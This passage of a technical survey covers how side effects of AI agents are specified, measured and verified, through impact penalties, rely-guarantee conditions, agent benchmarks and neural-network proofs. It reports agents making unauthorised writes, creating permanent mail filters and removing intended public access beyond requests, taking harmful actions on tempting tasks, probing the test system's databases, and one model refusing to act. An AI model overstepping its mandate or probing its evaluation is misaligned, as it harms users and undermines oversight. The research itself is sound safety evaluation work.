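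A measure of impact also doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of waste it produces. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The designer can choose auxiliary rewards that reflect the difference, but doing so requires knowing which effects are bad, and the penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

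Finally, the designer has to set λ, the weight on the impact penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that the useful range can be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to causing damage.

### Calibrating the weight

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight while the agent is working. They replace the auxiliary rewards with scores qᵢ from separate "overseers", which can be smaller language models. In state s the agent chooses the action a with the highest

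U(s, a) − λₜ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for the action and a₀ is a cautious default. After each step, the system observes a loss ℓₜ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α).

Here α is the violation rate the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and a safe step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen safe steps therefore cancel one violation, which corresponds to a violation rate of one in twenty.

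The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, the average loss is

α + (λ_T − λ₀)/(ηT).

Assume that the default never causes a loss, that every other action has a positive penalty, and that there are finitely many states and actions. Then there is a weight λ* above which the agent always chooses the default. Above λ* there are no losses and the weight falls, so it can never exceed λ* + η if it starts below that value. The average loss is therefore at most

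α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

This bound holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses, but it can be loose at first. For example, if λ* were 0.8 and λ₀ were 0, the bound for a target of 5% would still be 14% after 100 steps.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which players can lie, steal or hurt others to get ahead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game. The games don't have a no-op action, so the default was the action with the fewest violations.

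| Setting | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

In a test on coding tasks, the realised rates also stayed close to their targets. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations in the games, so the figures depend on that model's judgement. Outside a benchmark, reliable labels may arrive late or not at all. The bound tolerates limited delays and random errors, but the method cannot correct for violations that nobody detects.

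The rule also lowers the weight after every safe step, so over a long run the agent commits as many violations as the target permits. This may be acceptable for minor faults, but Overman and Bayati say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes. For a mail agent, permanently deleting the only copy of a contract could count as just one violation.

### Comparing two runs

An inaction baseline requires different evidence from a before-and-after relation. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines a trace property as a set of runs, which a system satisfies if all its runs are in the set. Every before-and-after relation is a trace property, so each run can be judged on its own. A *hyperproperty* is a set of sets of runs, so whether one run is acceptable can depend on the system's other runs.

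One of their examples is noninterference, in the form that removing the commands of users with secret clearance must make no difference to what other users see. A comparison with inaction has the same form, with the agent in place of the secret users:

Whenever a run with the agent and a run without it start in the same state and last equally long, every message except message 17 ends in the same folder in both runs.

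*A Temporal Logic of Security (2013)* calls this kind of requirement a 2-hyperproperty because it has to be checked on pairs of runs. A limit on average spending, like Clarkson and Schneider's limit on mean response time, has to be checked on all runs together. Proof methods also exist for such requirements. For example, *Hyper Hoare Logic (2023)* uses logical variables to identify the run a state belongs to and to record that run's initial values.

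An auditor cannot repeat a past run with the agent switched off. But if the environment is deterministic and the auditor has an exact model of it, the auditor can compute the inaction state from s₀ and the number of steps. The requirement then becomes a before-and-after relation again, and one run is enough to check it. The gridworld experiments had such a model, but nobody has an exact model of an environment that includes people.

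### When the environment involves chance

Suppose the colleague deletes message 16 in 20% of runs, whatever the agent does. Two runs can then end differently even if the agent is idle in both, so an agent that has no effect fails the requirement above. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety (2022)* describes this problem for noninterference, along with a weaker rule that requires only that some matching run exists. For the mail agent, the weaker rule would require that for every run with the agent, some run without it ends with the same folders, apart from message 17.

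This version is too weak to rule out side effects. An agent that always deleted message 16 would pass because the colleague sometimes deletes it too, even though the agent raises the probability of deletion from 20% to 100%.

Comparing probabilities would reveal that change. Lindner and colleagues also recommend this approach for chaotic environments, and credit the idea to Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. If every small movement eventually alters the weather, comparing individual runs penalises everything the agent does. But the probability of a storm may stay the same even though the storms occur on different days. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no penalty that compared probabilities in this way.

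An agent can affect whether a message is deleted even if the probability of deletion is the same with and without the agent. For example, if a colleague deletes message 16 in 20% of runs, an agent could restore it in those runs and delete it in a quarter of the others. The message would still end up deleted in 20% of runs, since a quarter of 80% is 20%. In a simulator, a tester can detect this by repeating a run with the same random numbers and the agent switched off. With a real mailbox, the tester can only estimate the two probabilities from many runs.

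### Rely and guarantee conditions

Computer scientists who study concurrent programs, which run at the same time and share data, can separate responsibilities without asking what would have happened otherwise. They use a method that Cliff Jones introduced in the early 1980s and that Hayes, Jones and Meinicke (2024) describe as a way to record acceptable interference. Bortin's logic and his proofs about Peterson's algorithm belong to this tradition.

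*Generalised rely-guarantee concurrency (2016)* sets out a form of specification that has a precondition p, a relation q between the initial and final states, and two relations between the states before and after a single step. Every step of the environment must satisfy the first of these, the *rely condition* r. If p and r hold, every step of the program must satisfy the second, the *guarantee condition* g, and the initial and final states must satisfy q.

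For the mail task, the environment includes the colleague. Writing x and x′ for the values before and after one step, the conditions could be:

- r: folder′(17) = folder(17), sent′ = sent and b′ = b;
- g: folder′(m) = folder(m) for every m other than 17, and sent′ = sent.

For the whole run, q requires

folder′(17) = Archive, sent′ = sent and b − b′ ≤ 5.

The clause that protects the other messages now applies to each of the agent's steps instead of to the comparison of initial and final states. The credit limit can stay in q because r forbids anyone else from changing the balance. The table shows who would be responsible for some possible steps.

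| Step | Condition | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| The colleague deletes message 16 | Satisfies r | Nobody has broken a rule |
| The agent deletes message 16 | Violates g | The agent |
| The agent moves message 16 back from Trash | Violates g | The agent |
| The colleague deletes invoice 17 | Violates r | The colleague |

The colleague's deletions do not count against the agent, so it gains nothing by obstructing the colleague. Retrieving message 16, which the initial-state baseline would reward, is now a violation. The drawback, as with a two-state invariant, is that g forbids harmless temporary moves.

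Several agents can share a mailbox if each agent's guarantee implies the rely conditions of all the others. If a second agent relies on invoice 17 staying where it is, its designer can see that the two agents are incompatible before either one runs.

The standard definitions are too lenient about what happens after the environment breaks r. In *Operational methods in semantics (2025)*, the program has no obligations in a run where the environment breaks the rely condition, even if this happens after the program has stopped. *Restructuring a concurrent refinement algebra (2024)* likens a failed rely condition to Edsger Dijkstra's "abort" command, after which a program may do anything. But an agent should not be allowed to empty the Receipts folder because a colleague deleted the invoice. It is safer to require g at every step of the agent, even after the environment breaks r, and to excuse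 only a failure to achieve q.

Relations on single steps also limit what an author can say about the environment. *Designing a semantic model for a wide-spectrum language with concurrency (2016)* explains that Jones required r to cover any number of environment steps between two steps of the program. "The colleague deletes at most one message" does not qualify, because two such steps can delete two messages. A history variable that counts deletions would help. Jones and Yatapanage (2019) found that the last step in developing a concurrent garbage collector (which frees memory that a running program no longer needs) seemed to be just beyond what these relations can express.

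Checking the conditions takes only one run, but it requires a log of who took each step, which snapshots from before and after the run do not provide. If the agent and the colleague use the same login, the mail server may not be able to distinguish their actions. The author also has to decide whether automatic actions belong to the agent or to the environment, such as when a mail rule sends the supplier a notice because the agent archived the invoice.

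Even a complete log records only who carried out a step, not who caused it. Suppose the agent writes in the team's chat, which is outside the mailbox, that message 16 is spam, and the colleague then deletes message 16. The deletion satisfies r, and the agent has taken no forbidden step. A comparison with inaction would count the deletion as the agent's effect if someone could establish what the colleague would have done without the comment.

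## What tests of language-model agents have found

A benchmark for language-model agents usually gives the agent a task in simulated office or shop software. A program called the scorer checks whether the agent succeeded. What the scorer compares determines whether the benchmark reveals side effects.

### Target databases and checks for unexpected changes

τ-bench, released in 2024, tests agents that serve the customers of a simulated shop or airline. Each task has a reference list of actions that would solve it. As Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, describes, the scorer carries out these actions from the initial database and checks whether the agent's final database matches the result. It also checks that the agent's replies contain certain pieces of text. Since each task has a fixed initial state, the reference result works as a stored answer, and nobody has to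 write a relation.

Accounts differ on whether τ-bench detects changes to unrelated records. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) write in *Agent-Diff* that it does not check for them. But Chen describes a comparison of hashes, short fingerprints computed from the database. If the hash covers the whole database, any extra change makes the run fail. The verdict doesn't separate side effects from other failures, so an agent that did nothing would get the same result as one that did the task but also cancelled another customer's order.

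AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, has 750 tasks in nine simulated consumer apps. Its tests check for the required changes and, separately, for unexpected ones. An agent can therefore solve a task in a way the designers did not foresee, as long as it changes nothing it shouldn't.

### A full state diff, step by step

Agent-Diff computes everything that changed. Pysklo and colleagues built replicas of four services: Slack for messaging, Box for files, Linear for project management and Google Calendar. Each replica keeps its state in database tables, where every row has a unique key. The scorer works in four steps:

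1. It copies the tables before the agent starts.
2. It copies them again after the agent stops.
3. It sorts the differences into three sets: rows added, rows deleted, and rows that have the same key but different contents.
4. It compares these sets with the task's assertions.

The paper's formula defines the added rows as all rows in the second copy that are not in the first. Taken literally, this would include the new version of every altered row, so the first two sets have to be computed by comparing keys instead of whole rows.

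An assertion gives the type of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the expected number of matching rows. For the mail task, it could require exactly one altered message, with number 17 and folder "Archive". The task's author also lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Every change must then match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. Here is how the scorer would treat the run that archived the whole mailbox, if the author had chosen to ignore the credit balance:

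| Change | Explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Message 17: Inbox to Archive | Assertion | Allowed |
| Message 16: Inbox to Archive | None | Side effect |
| Message 18: Receipts to Archive | None | Side effect |
| Balance: 40 to 39 | Ignored field | Allowed |

This rule is a frame condition of the "modifies" kind. Its weak point is the list of ignored fields, which the agent can change in any way. An author might ignore the balance because good runs use different numbers of credits, but the scorer would then allow the agent to spend all 40.

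Let *clean* be 1 if every change has an explanation and 0 otherwise. The score for a task is

clean × (number of assertions satisfied),

so a single unexplained change reduces the score to zero, however much of the task the agent completed.

The benchmark has 224 tasks, which require between 1 and 24 calls to the service. Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, at first without documentation for the services. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, earning 88.1% of the available points and passing 76% of tasks. Llama 4 Scout did worst, earning 38.0% of the points and passing 29% of tasks. Giving the models the relevant documentation raised the average pass rate by seven percentage points.

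Pysklo and colleagues don't report how many failures came from side effects. They had a language model label the errors in about 4,000 runs, and it found reasoning failures in 53.6% of them and wrong parameters in 43.3%. None of their six error categories covers unrequested changes. The pass rates don't show these separately either, since a run fails whether the agent missed the goal or changed something else. The scorer does compute *clean* for every run, so reporting it separately would show how many failures came from side effects.

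### Reaching the goal with an unauthorised action

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same separation on another benchmark, SABENCH. In one task, a user asks the agent to respond to a client's urgent complaint about timeouts, and the company's ticket system already has an open ticket about the problem. Four of the eleven models tested replied to the client as asked but also added a comment to the ticket.

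SABENCH has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. Each task lists the writes that the user has authorised, a write being any action that changes the state. The only automatic exception allows the agent to mark a message as read when it also does something else with that message, such as replying to it. After a run, the scorer extracts the successful writes W from the log and replays them on the initial state to check the goal. It separately computes

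unauthorised writes = W \ (A ∪ B),

where A is the set of authorised writes, B contains the permitted "mark as read" actions, and \ removes the members of the second set from the first.

The designers built four kinds of trap into the tasks:

| Trap | Example of an unauthorised write | Runs with such a write |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forwarding one of two emails that fit the request, without asking which | 38.8% |
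| Overreach | Replying to a customer and also commenting on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
| Mis-targeting | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Moving a meeting and sending unrequested invitations to outside partners | 6.5% |

Each model attempted each task once, which gave 2,211 runs. The agents met the goal in 89.2% of these runs and made at least one unauthorised write in 15.2%. Among the runs that met the goal, 12.8% contained an unauthorised write.

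The 12.8% figure overstates how much a goal check misses. The 45 ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions because the agent should ask a question before it changes anything. The scorer treats an empty list of conditions as satisfied, so every run on these tasks counts as meeting the goal, even if the agent guessed instead of asking.

| | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
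| Runs | 495 | 1,716 | 2,211 |
| Goal met | 495 | 1,477 | 1,972 |
| Unauthorised write | 192 | 145 | 337 |
| Both | 192 | 60 | 252 |

On the other tasks, where the goal check has something to test, 60 of the 1,477 successful runs (4.1%, 95% confidence interval 2.2% to 6.4%) contained an unauthorised write.

The same counts show that, on the unambiguous tasks, a goal check alone would have counted 60 of the 145 runs with unauthorised writes (41%) as ordinary successes. It failed the other 85 because the agent had not achieved the goal either. An agent that replies to the wrong email, for example, may never reply to the right one. Unauthorised writes were far more common in failed runs (85 of 239) than in successful ones.

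### Where the unauthorised writes occurred

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also reports that unauthorised writes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a series or thread, or when related records existed in another tool. The counts behind its percentages show that the ambiguous tasks account for this difference:

| Situation | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
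| Target is part of a series or thread | 22.1% | 76.1% | 8.5% |
| Related records in another tool | 21.0% | 62.2% | 6.9% |
| Outside recipients within reach | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9.1% |
| Isolated target | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |

Linked records did not make unauthorised writes more common when the request was clear. When the request was ambiguous, agents seldom asked for clarification if the candidates were part of a series, a thread or a set of linked records, even though they had been instructed to ask instead of guessing.

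The models differed widely in how often they made unauthorised writes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 met the goal about equally often, in 87.6% and 88.1% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate of unauthorised writes, 5.5%, but it asked the most unnecessary questions, in 17.3% of its runs on unambiguous tasks. Unnecessary questions matter because an agent that always asked would make no unauthorised writes but complete no tasks.

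### Writes and state diffs

SABENCH examines the writes along the run and does not compute a state diff. The two checks can disagree in either direction:

- If the agent deletes message 18 and then restores it, the log contains two unauthorised writes, but the diff is empty.
- If the agent makes only authorised writes and the mail system automatically sends the supplier a notice, the log of writes looks correct, but the diff contains an extra sent message.

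SABENCH's rule is therefore closer to a guarantee condition, which applies to each of the agent's steps, than to a relation between initial and final states. So its 15.2% figure does not measure how often agents break such a relation.

The most frequent unauthorised writes were email replies, ticket comments, cancelled meetings and new calendar events. These normally leave a lasting change, so comparing the initial and final states would reveal them if the state included sent mail. This suggests that a before-and-after relation would catch many side effects that a goal check misses. The tasks and logs are public, so anyone could compute the final states and find exactly how often a given relation catches these side effects.

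### Disagreement about what the user authorised

The result also depends on which writes the task's author counts as authorised. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 possible writes without seeing the scorer's verdicts. At least two gave the same definite answer for 78 writes, and this majority answer matched the scorer's verdict on 72. In all six disagreements, the scorer had flagged a write that the majority considered authorised, so the scorer seems too strict rather than too lenient. The remaining 28 writes had no majority for either answer.

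More permissive rules lowered the overall rate, but the large differences between models remained. The rate fell from 15.2% to 13.3% when the rules allowed any extra operation on an object that the agent already had permission to change. It fell to 7.6%, half the original rate, when the rules counted only writes that people outside the organisation could see.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* then tests two additional instructions on 115 of the tasks. One tells the agent to ask for confirmation before it contacts outsiders or changes anything the user did not name. The other tells it to list all its intended writes before making any. The table gives the percentage of runs with unauthorised writes, followed by the percentage that met the goal.

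| Model | No extra instruction | Ask for confirmation | List writes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3 / 95.7 | 5.2 / 79.1 | 13.0 / 91.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2 / 93.9 | 12.2 / 80.0 | 20.0 / 87.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3 / 97.4 | 7.0 / 84.3 | 13.0 / 95.7 |

Telling agents to ask for confirmation cut unauthorised runs by between half and roughly 70%, but agents also completed fewer tasks. Part of that loss may come from the test's design, which has no simulated user to answer questions. An agent that stops to ask on an unambiguous task therefore fails it, whereas a real user could approve the action. Telling agents to list their writes first reduced task completion less, but the drop in unauthorised runs was statistically significant only for Qwen. Nothing enforced either instruction, and every model still made some unauthorised writes.

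### Newer models and repeated attempts

SABENCH tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as well, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox-Bench, has 507 tasks in areas such as retail, hotel bookings and car insurance. The scorer examines the final database and rejects any run with wrong, missing or extra effects.

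Each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, but it succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of tasks. Kimi K3 averaged 57.4% and succeeded in all 20 attempts on 17.6% of tasks. Testing whether an agent meets a safety specification on every run requires this kind of repetition, because a single success doesn't show how often the agent would fail the same task.

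Li, Ko and colleagues also labelled each failed attempt with its main problem. One label, "wrong state update", means that the agent changed something successfully but left the wrong result, for example by updating the wrong record. Multiplying its share of failures by the failure rate gives its share of all attempts:

| Model | Failed attempts | Failures labelled "wrong state update" | Share of all attempts |
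|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.9% | 8.7% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 41.7% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The newer models have lower rates, but the label also covers wrong changes to the right record, so these rates don't measure side effects alone. Each failure also gets only one label, so an agent that mishandled a tool error and then altered someone else's booking may be counted under "tool usage", which accounts for 97% of GPT-6 Astra's failures. As with Agent-Diff, the scorer checks for extra effects, but the published breakdown doesn't list them separately.

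### Tasks that invite harmful actions

*CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Google Calendar, Google Docs and Google Drive. The scorer compares database snapshots from before and after each run. Of the 44 tasks, 20 measure ordinary competence and 24 tempt the agent to do something harmful, such as sharing confidential files. Scores on these 24 tasks run from −1 to 1, with 0 for doing nothing and a negative score for a harmful action.

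With instructions for using the services and a list of safety rules, agents completed between 39% and 64% of the ordinary tasks. They took a harmful action in 7% to 33% of runs on tasks chosen to provoke violations, so the rates of harmful action could differ in everyday use. More capable agents weren't consistently safer. Among models tested in the same agent software, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, at 63%, but took a harmful action in 23% of runs. GPT-5.4 had a success rate of 53% and took a harmful action in 7% of runs, partly because it sometimes refused to act at all.

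Some of the harm came from agents doing more than the user asked. When a user asked for a one-time cleanup of a mailbox, Claude Opus 4.6 created more than 23 permanent filters, which would keep sorting new mail after the run ended. When a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to secure sensitive files, it also removed public access to a blog draft that was intentionally public. A goal check limited to the old messages and the sensitive files would miss both changes, but a full diff of the initial and final states would show them.

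Li, Choe and colleagues also found that all six models probed the test system itself, for instance by trying to reach its databases. The researchers had stored the task files where the agent's account had no access, to stop agents from reading the answers. The initial snapshot also needs to be stored where the agent's account can't reach it.

### When the scorer is wrong

A scorer can have side effects. Chen found that τ-bench's scorer resets the database, carries out the reference actions and leaves the result in place. Its first verdict is correct because it records the agent's final state before the reset. But Chen's test software scored each run again after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the scorer compared that solution with itself.

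The database check had recorded 4,194 passes in 4,320 runs. When Chen replayed the agents' logged actions on a clean database, only 2,883 runs passed. The overall success rate, which also depends on the agents' replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction lowered each agent's result by 24 to 34 percentage points and changed which agent ranked first. τ-bench's own software does not read the database a second time, so the defect does not affect its results. Chen attributes the unsafe side effect to the benchmark and the second reading to his own code.

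Chen proposes eight tests for scorers. The first requires that calling the scorer not change the state it grades, which is the relation s′ = s applied to the scorer instead of the agent. Others use runs whose correct result is known. A run in which the agent does nothing must fail, and the reference solution must pass. Chen deliberately introduced 57 defects into scorers for three sets of tasks, and the tests detected 54. The method did not transfer to a second, independently written benchmark.

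The simplest precaution for a before-and-after check is to take the final snapshot as soon as the agent stops, before the scorer or any other program can change the state. The scorer should then work on copies.

### What a clean test record certifies

Suppose an agent completes 300 test runs without violating its specification. If its true violation rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of such a clean record is

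(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

For p = 1%, this is about 4.9%, and for any higher rate it is lower still. A tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 1%. For n clean runs, the limit is roughly 3/n:

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the violation rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An agent with a low violation rate can still commit many violations if people use it often. At a rate of 0.1% per task, it has a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent tasks.

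The calculation assumes that the scorer detects every violation. If it detects only half, the upper bound on the true rate after 300 runs with no detected violations is about 2% instead of 1%.

The runs also have to be independent draws from the tasks the agent will face. Running 15 tasks 20 times each produces 300 results but little evidence about how the agent would do on a sixteenth task. Tasks from the same template share the same trap, so their results tend to be correlated. *Task Success Is Not Enough* therefore bases its confidence intervals on its 47 task templates, not its 2,211 runs.

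The upper limit on the rate of harmful actions applies only to the distribution the tester sampled, including the initial states, the requests, the tools and the agent's instructions. In ClawsBench, Claude Opus 4.6 took no harmful actions on the 24 risky tasks when it had neither the service instructions nor the safety rules. With five attempts per task, that is about 120 clean runs, which would put the upper limit at about 2.5% if the runs were independent. But the agent completed none of the ordinary tasks under the same conditions, because it could barely use the services. With both the instructions and the safety rules, it took harmful actions in 23% of runs on the same risky tasks.

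## Proving the relation for a neural-network policy

A policy can pass many test runs and still violate the relation rarely. A proof can establish that every run from a given set of initial states satisfies R(s, s′), as long as its assumptions hold. Researchers have proved that small neural networks controlling simulated vehicles and machines meet certain requirements. Most of these requirements concern single states, so proving a relation between initial and final states takes some extra work.

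### What a proof needs

A proof needs five things:

- a set S₀ of initial states;
- an environment model, which gives the possible next states for each state and action;
- the policy network, with all its weights;
- a stopping rule, which determines when a run ends;
- the relation R.

*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) notes that most work on verifying neural networks deals with a single use of the network, such as classifying one image. But an agent uses its network repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) argues that safety claims are much weaker if they ignore the environment.

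*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) includes the environment and also allows the agent to have a memory. At each step, the policy takes an observation o and the current memory h and returns an action and an updated memory. The proof therefore has to track the environment's state and the agent's memory, and S₀ must include the memory's possible starting values. The environment model gives a set of possible next states without probabilities, and the proof has to cover all of them.

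A simple example is a robot with a battery. The initial charge e₀ is between 50 and 100 units, and the run stops after five steps. At each step, the policy network reads the charge and sets the motor's power, and the environment model subtracts that amount from the charge. Suppose a verifier, a program that searches for proofs, has established that the network's output is between 0.8 and 1 for every charge from 45 to 100. The relation to prove is

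e₀ − e′ ≤ 5.

### Bounding a network's outputs

Many networks consist of layers that compute weighted sums and then apply the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x). The simplest way to bound such a network's outputs is to pass an interval through each operation. If x₁ and x₂ are both in [0, 1], then −x₁ + x₂ is in [−1, 1], and ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) is in [0, 1].

Intervals are fast to compute, but they can be far too wide. Hosseini and colleagues give the example of a small network with a memory z, which starts at 0:

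- y₁ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

The network receives new inputs between 0 and 1 at each step, and the task is to prove that z is at most 2 after three steps. z is always 0, because y₁ can never exceed y₂, but interval bounds are too loose to prove even the limit of 2. The intervals for y₁ and y₂ are [0, 1] and [0, 2], which allow y₁ − y₂ to be as large as 1, so the upper bound on z rises by 1 at each step and reaches 3. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs.

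Linear bounds preserve part of the dependence. When x is in [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most x/2 + 1/2. Since x₁ + x₂ is never negative, y₂ is exactly x₁ + x₂. This gives

y₁ − y₂ ≤ (−x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1/2 − (x₁ + x₂) = 1/2 − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2 ≤ 1/2.

The bound on z after three steps is now 1.5, which is low enough.

An exact answer requires mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 if its input is negative and 1 if it is positive. The solver searches through combinations of values for these variables, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Hosseini and colleagues reduce the work by computing fast bounds first. If the bounds determine a variable's value, as they do for y₂, the solver doesn't have to search over it.

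The verifier unrolls the loop between the policy and its environment. At each step, it computes the possible actions, applies the environment model, and uses the resulting states as the next inputs. An exact method encodes each step with its own variables and constraints, so a ten-step run of a policy with 64 ReLUs has 640 on/off choices before any simplification. The environment model must also be in a form the verifier can handle, so Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in their physical models with piecewise-linear approximations.

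### Why the set of final states is not enough

Unrolling the loop is a form of reachability analysis, which Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe as determining whether a system can ever get from one state to an undesirable or target state. The usual result is a set that contains every state the system can be in after a given number of steps. For the battery, the sets are:

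| Step | Lowest charge | Highest charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 49 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 48 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 47 | 97.6 |
| 4 | 46 | 96.8 |
| 5 | 45 | 96 |

The initial charge is in [50, 100] and the final charge is in [45, 96]. These intervals are enough to prove a final-state condition such as e′ ≥ 40, but they don't prove that the robot used at most 5 units, because they don't rule out a run that starts at 100 and ends at 45, a loss of 55.

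Computing the final set more accurately would not help. If each step can use anywhere from 0.8 to 1 unit, every final charge in [45, 96] is possible, but the set does not record which initial charge leads to which final charge. Once each final charge is paired with its initial charge, the proof is immediate, because five steps use at most 5 units whatever the initial charge.

### Keeping the link to the initial state

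One remedy is to divide the initial states into narrow slices and analyse each separately. For initial charges from a to a + w, the final charge is between a − 5 and a + w − 4, so the bound on the loss is w + 5. Fifty slices of width 1 give a bound of 6, and 500 slices of width 0.1 give 5.1. No finite number of slices gives exactly 5. Each further variable multiplies the number of slices, so 50 slices for each of three variables make 125,000 combinations. Mazouni and colleagues describe a tool, ProVe, that repeatedly splits a network's input ranges in a similar way and processes the pieces in parallel.

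Another remedy is a frozen copy of the initial state. The author adds a variable c to the environment model, with

- c₀ = e₀
- cₜ₊₁ = cₜ

The relation then becomes c′ − e′ ≤ 5, a condition on the final state alone. This is the same technique as the auxiliary variable x₀ in a Hoare triple. It is useful because many verifiers accept only requirements on single states. For example, the specifications of Hosseini and colleagues combine linear inequalities about the state at one moment with temporal operators.

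A frozen copy helps only if the verifier preserves the connection between the copy and the current value. With separate intervals, c is in [50, 100] and e is in [45, 96], so the bound on c − e is still 55. A method that can store inequalities between variables can maintain c − e ≤ t from step to step. An exact encoding also preserves the connection, and the copy adds no switches to it because copying a value involves no ReLU. Freezing a copy requires an extra variable for every quantity that R compares with its initial value. For the mail relation, that means a second copy of the whole folder assignment.

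Intervals don't suit variables such as folders. Mazouni and colleagues describe a method by Vinzent and colleagues (2022) that instead groups states by yes-or-no statements and checks whether the policy can lead to an unsafe group. With a frozen copy, one statement could be "message 18 is in its initial folder". However, a person has to supply the statements, and most of the method's optimisations work only for ReLU networks.

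A verifier can also express the final state as a function of the initial one. A *zonotope* does this with symbols that can each take any value from −1 to 1. With α for the uncertainty in the initial charge and βₜ for the uncertainty in the loss at step t, the battery becomes

- e₀ = 75 + 25α
- loss at step t = 0.9 + 0.1βₜ
- e₅ = 70.5 + 25α − 0.1(β₁ + … + β₅)

Subtracting the final charge from the initial charge cancels α:

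e₀ − e₅ = 4.5 + 0.1(β₁ + … + β₅).

The loss is therefore between 4 and 5.

The number of symbols grows during the run because the verifier adds one for the uncertainty at each step and one for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. For an input x in [−1, 1], it can write ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + β/4, where β accounts for the error. To save memory and time, a tool may merge several symbols into one. If it merges α with the others, the final charge becomes 70.5 + 25.5γ, where γ is a new symbol. This describes the same interval, [45, 96], but α no longer cancels, and the bound on the loss goes back to 55. To preserve the dependency, a method must therefore keep the symbols for the initial state separate throughout the run.

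*Taylor models* express a final value as a polynomial in the initial values plus an error interval. For the battery, the final charge is e₀ − 4.5 plus an error between −0.5 and 0.5. The polynomial can also describe curved relationships, such as a loss that depends on the square of the speed. However, the number of terms rises quickly with the number of variables. A degree-3 polynomial can have 286 terms with ten variables and 176,851 with 100. The error interval may also widen at each step until the bound is useless. Verisig 2.0, a 2021 tool that Hosseini and colleagues cite, uses Taylor models for neural-network controllers.

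### Runs of any length

Unrolling works only for a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, in their setting, an algorithm can decide whether any requirement with a time limit holds, but no algorithm can decide this for all requirements without a time limit. Some of those may still be provable by induction.

Let I(s₀, s) be a relation between the initial state and the current state. It proves R for runs of any length if it meets three conditions:

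- *Start:* I(s₀, s₀) holds for every s₀ in S₀.
- *Step:* if I(s₀, s) holds and the run does not stop at s, then I(s₀, s₁) holds for every state s₁ that can come next.
- *Stop:* if I(s₀, s) holds and the run stops at s, then R(s₀, s) holds.

The start and step conditions make I a two-state invariant. For the battery, the state needs a counter t for the number of steps so far, and a suitable invariant is

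0.8t ≤ e₀ − e ≤ t and t ≤ 5.

The run stops when t = 5. The three conditions hold for these reasons:

- *Start:* t = 0 and e = e₀, so the first part of the invariant reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, and 0 ≤ 5.
- *Step:* the run continues only if t is at most 4. The next step uses between 0.8 and 1 unit, so the total loss is then between 0.8(t + 1) and t + 1, and the new count is at most 5.
- *Stop:* t = 5, so the loss is between 4 and 5, which satisfies R.

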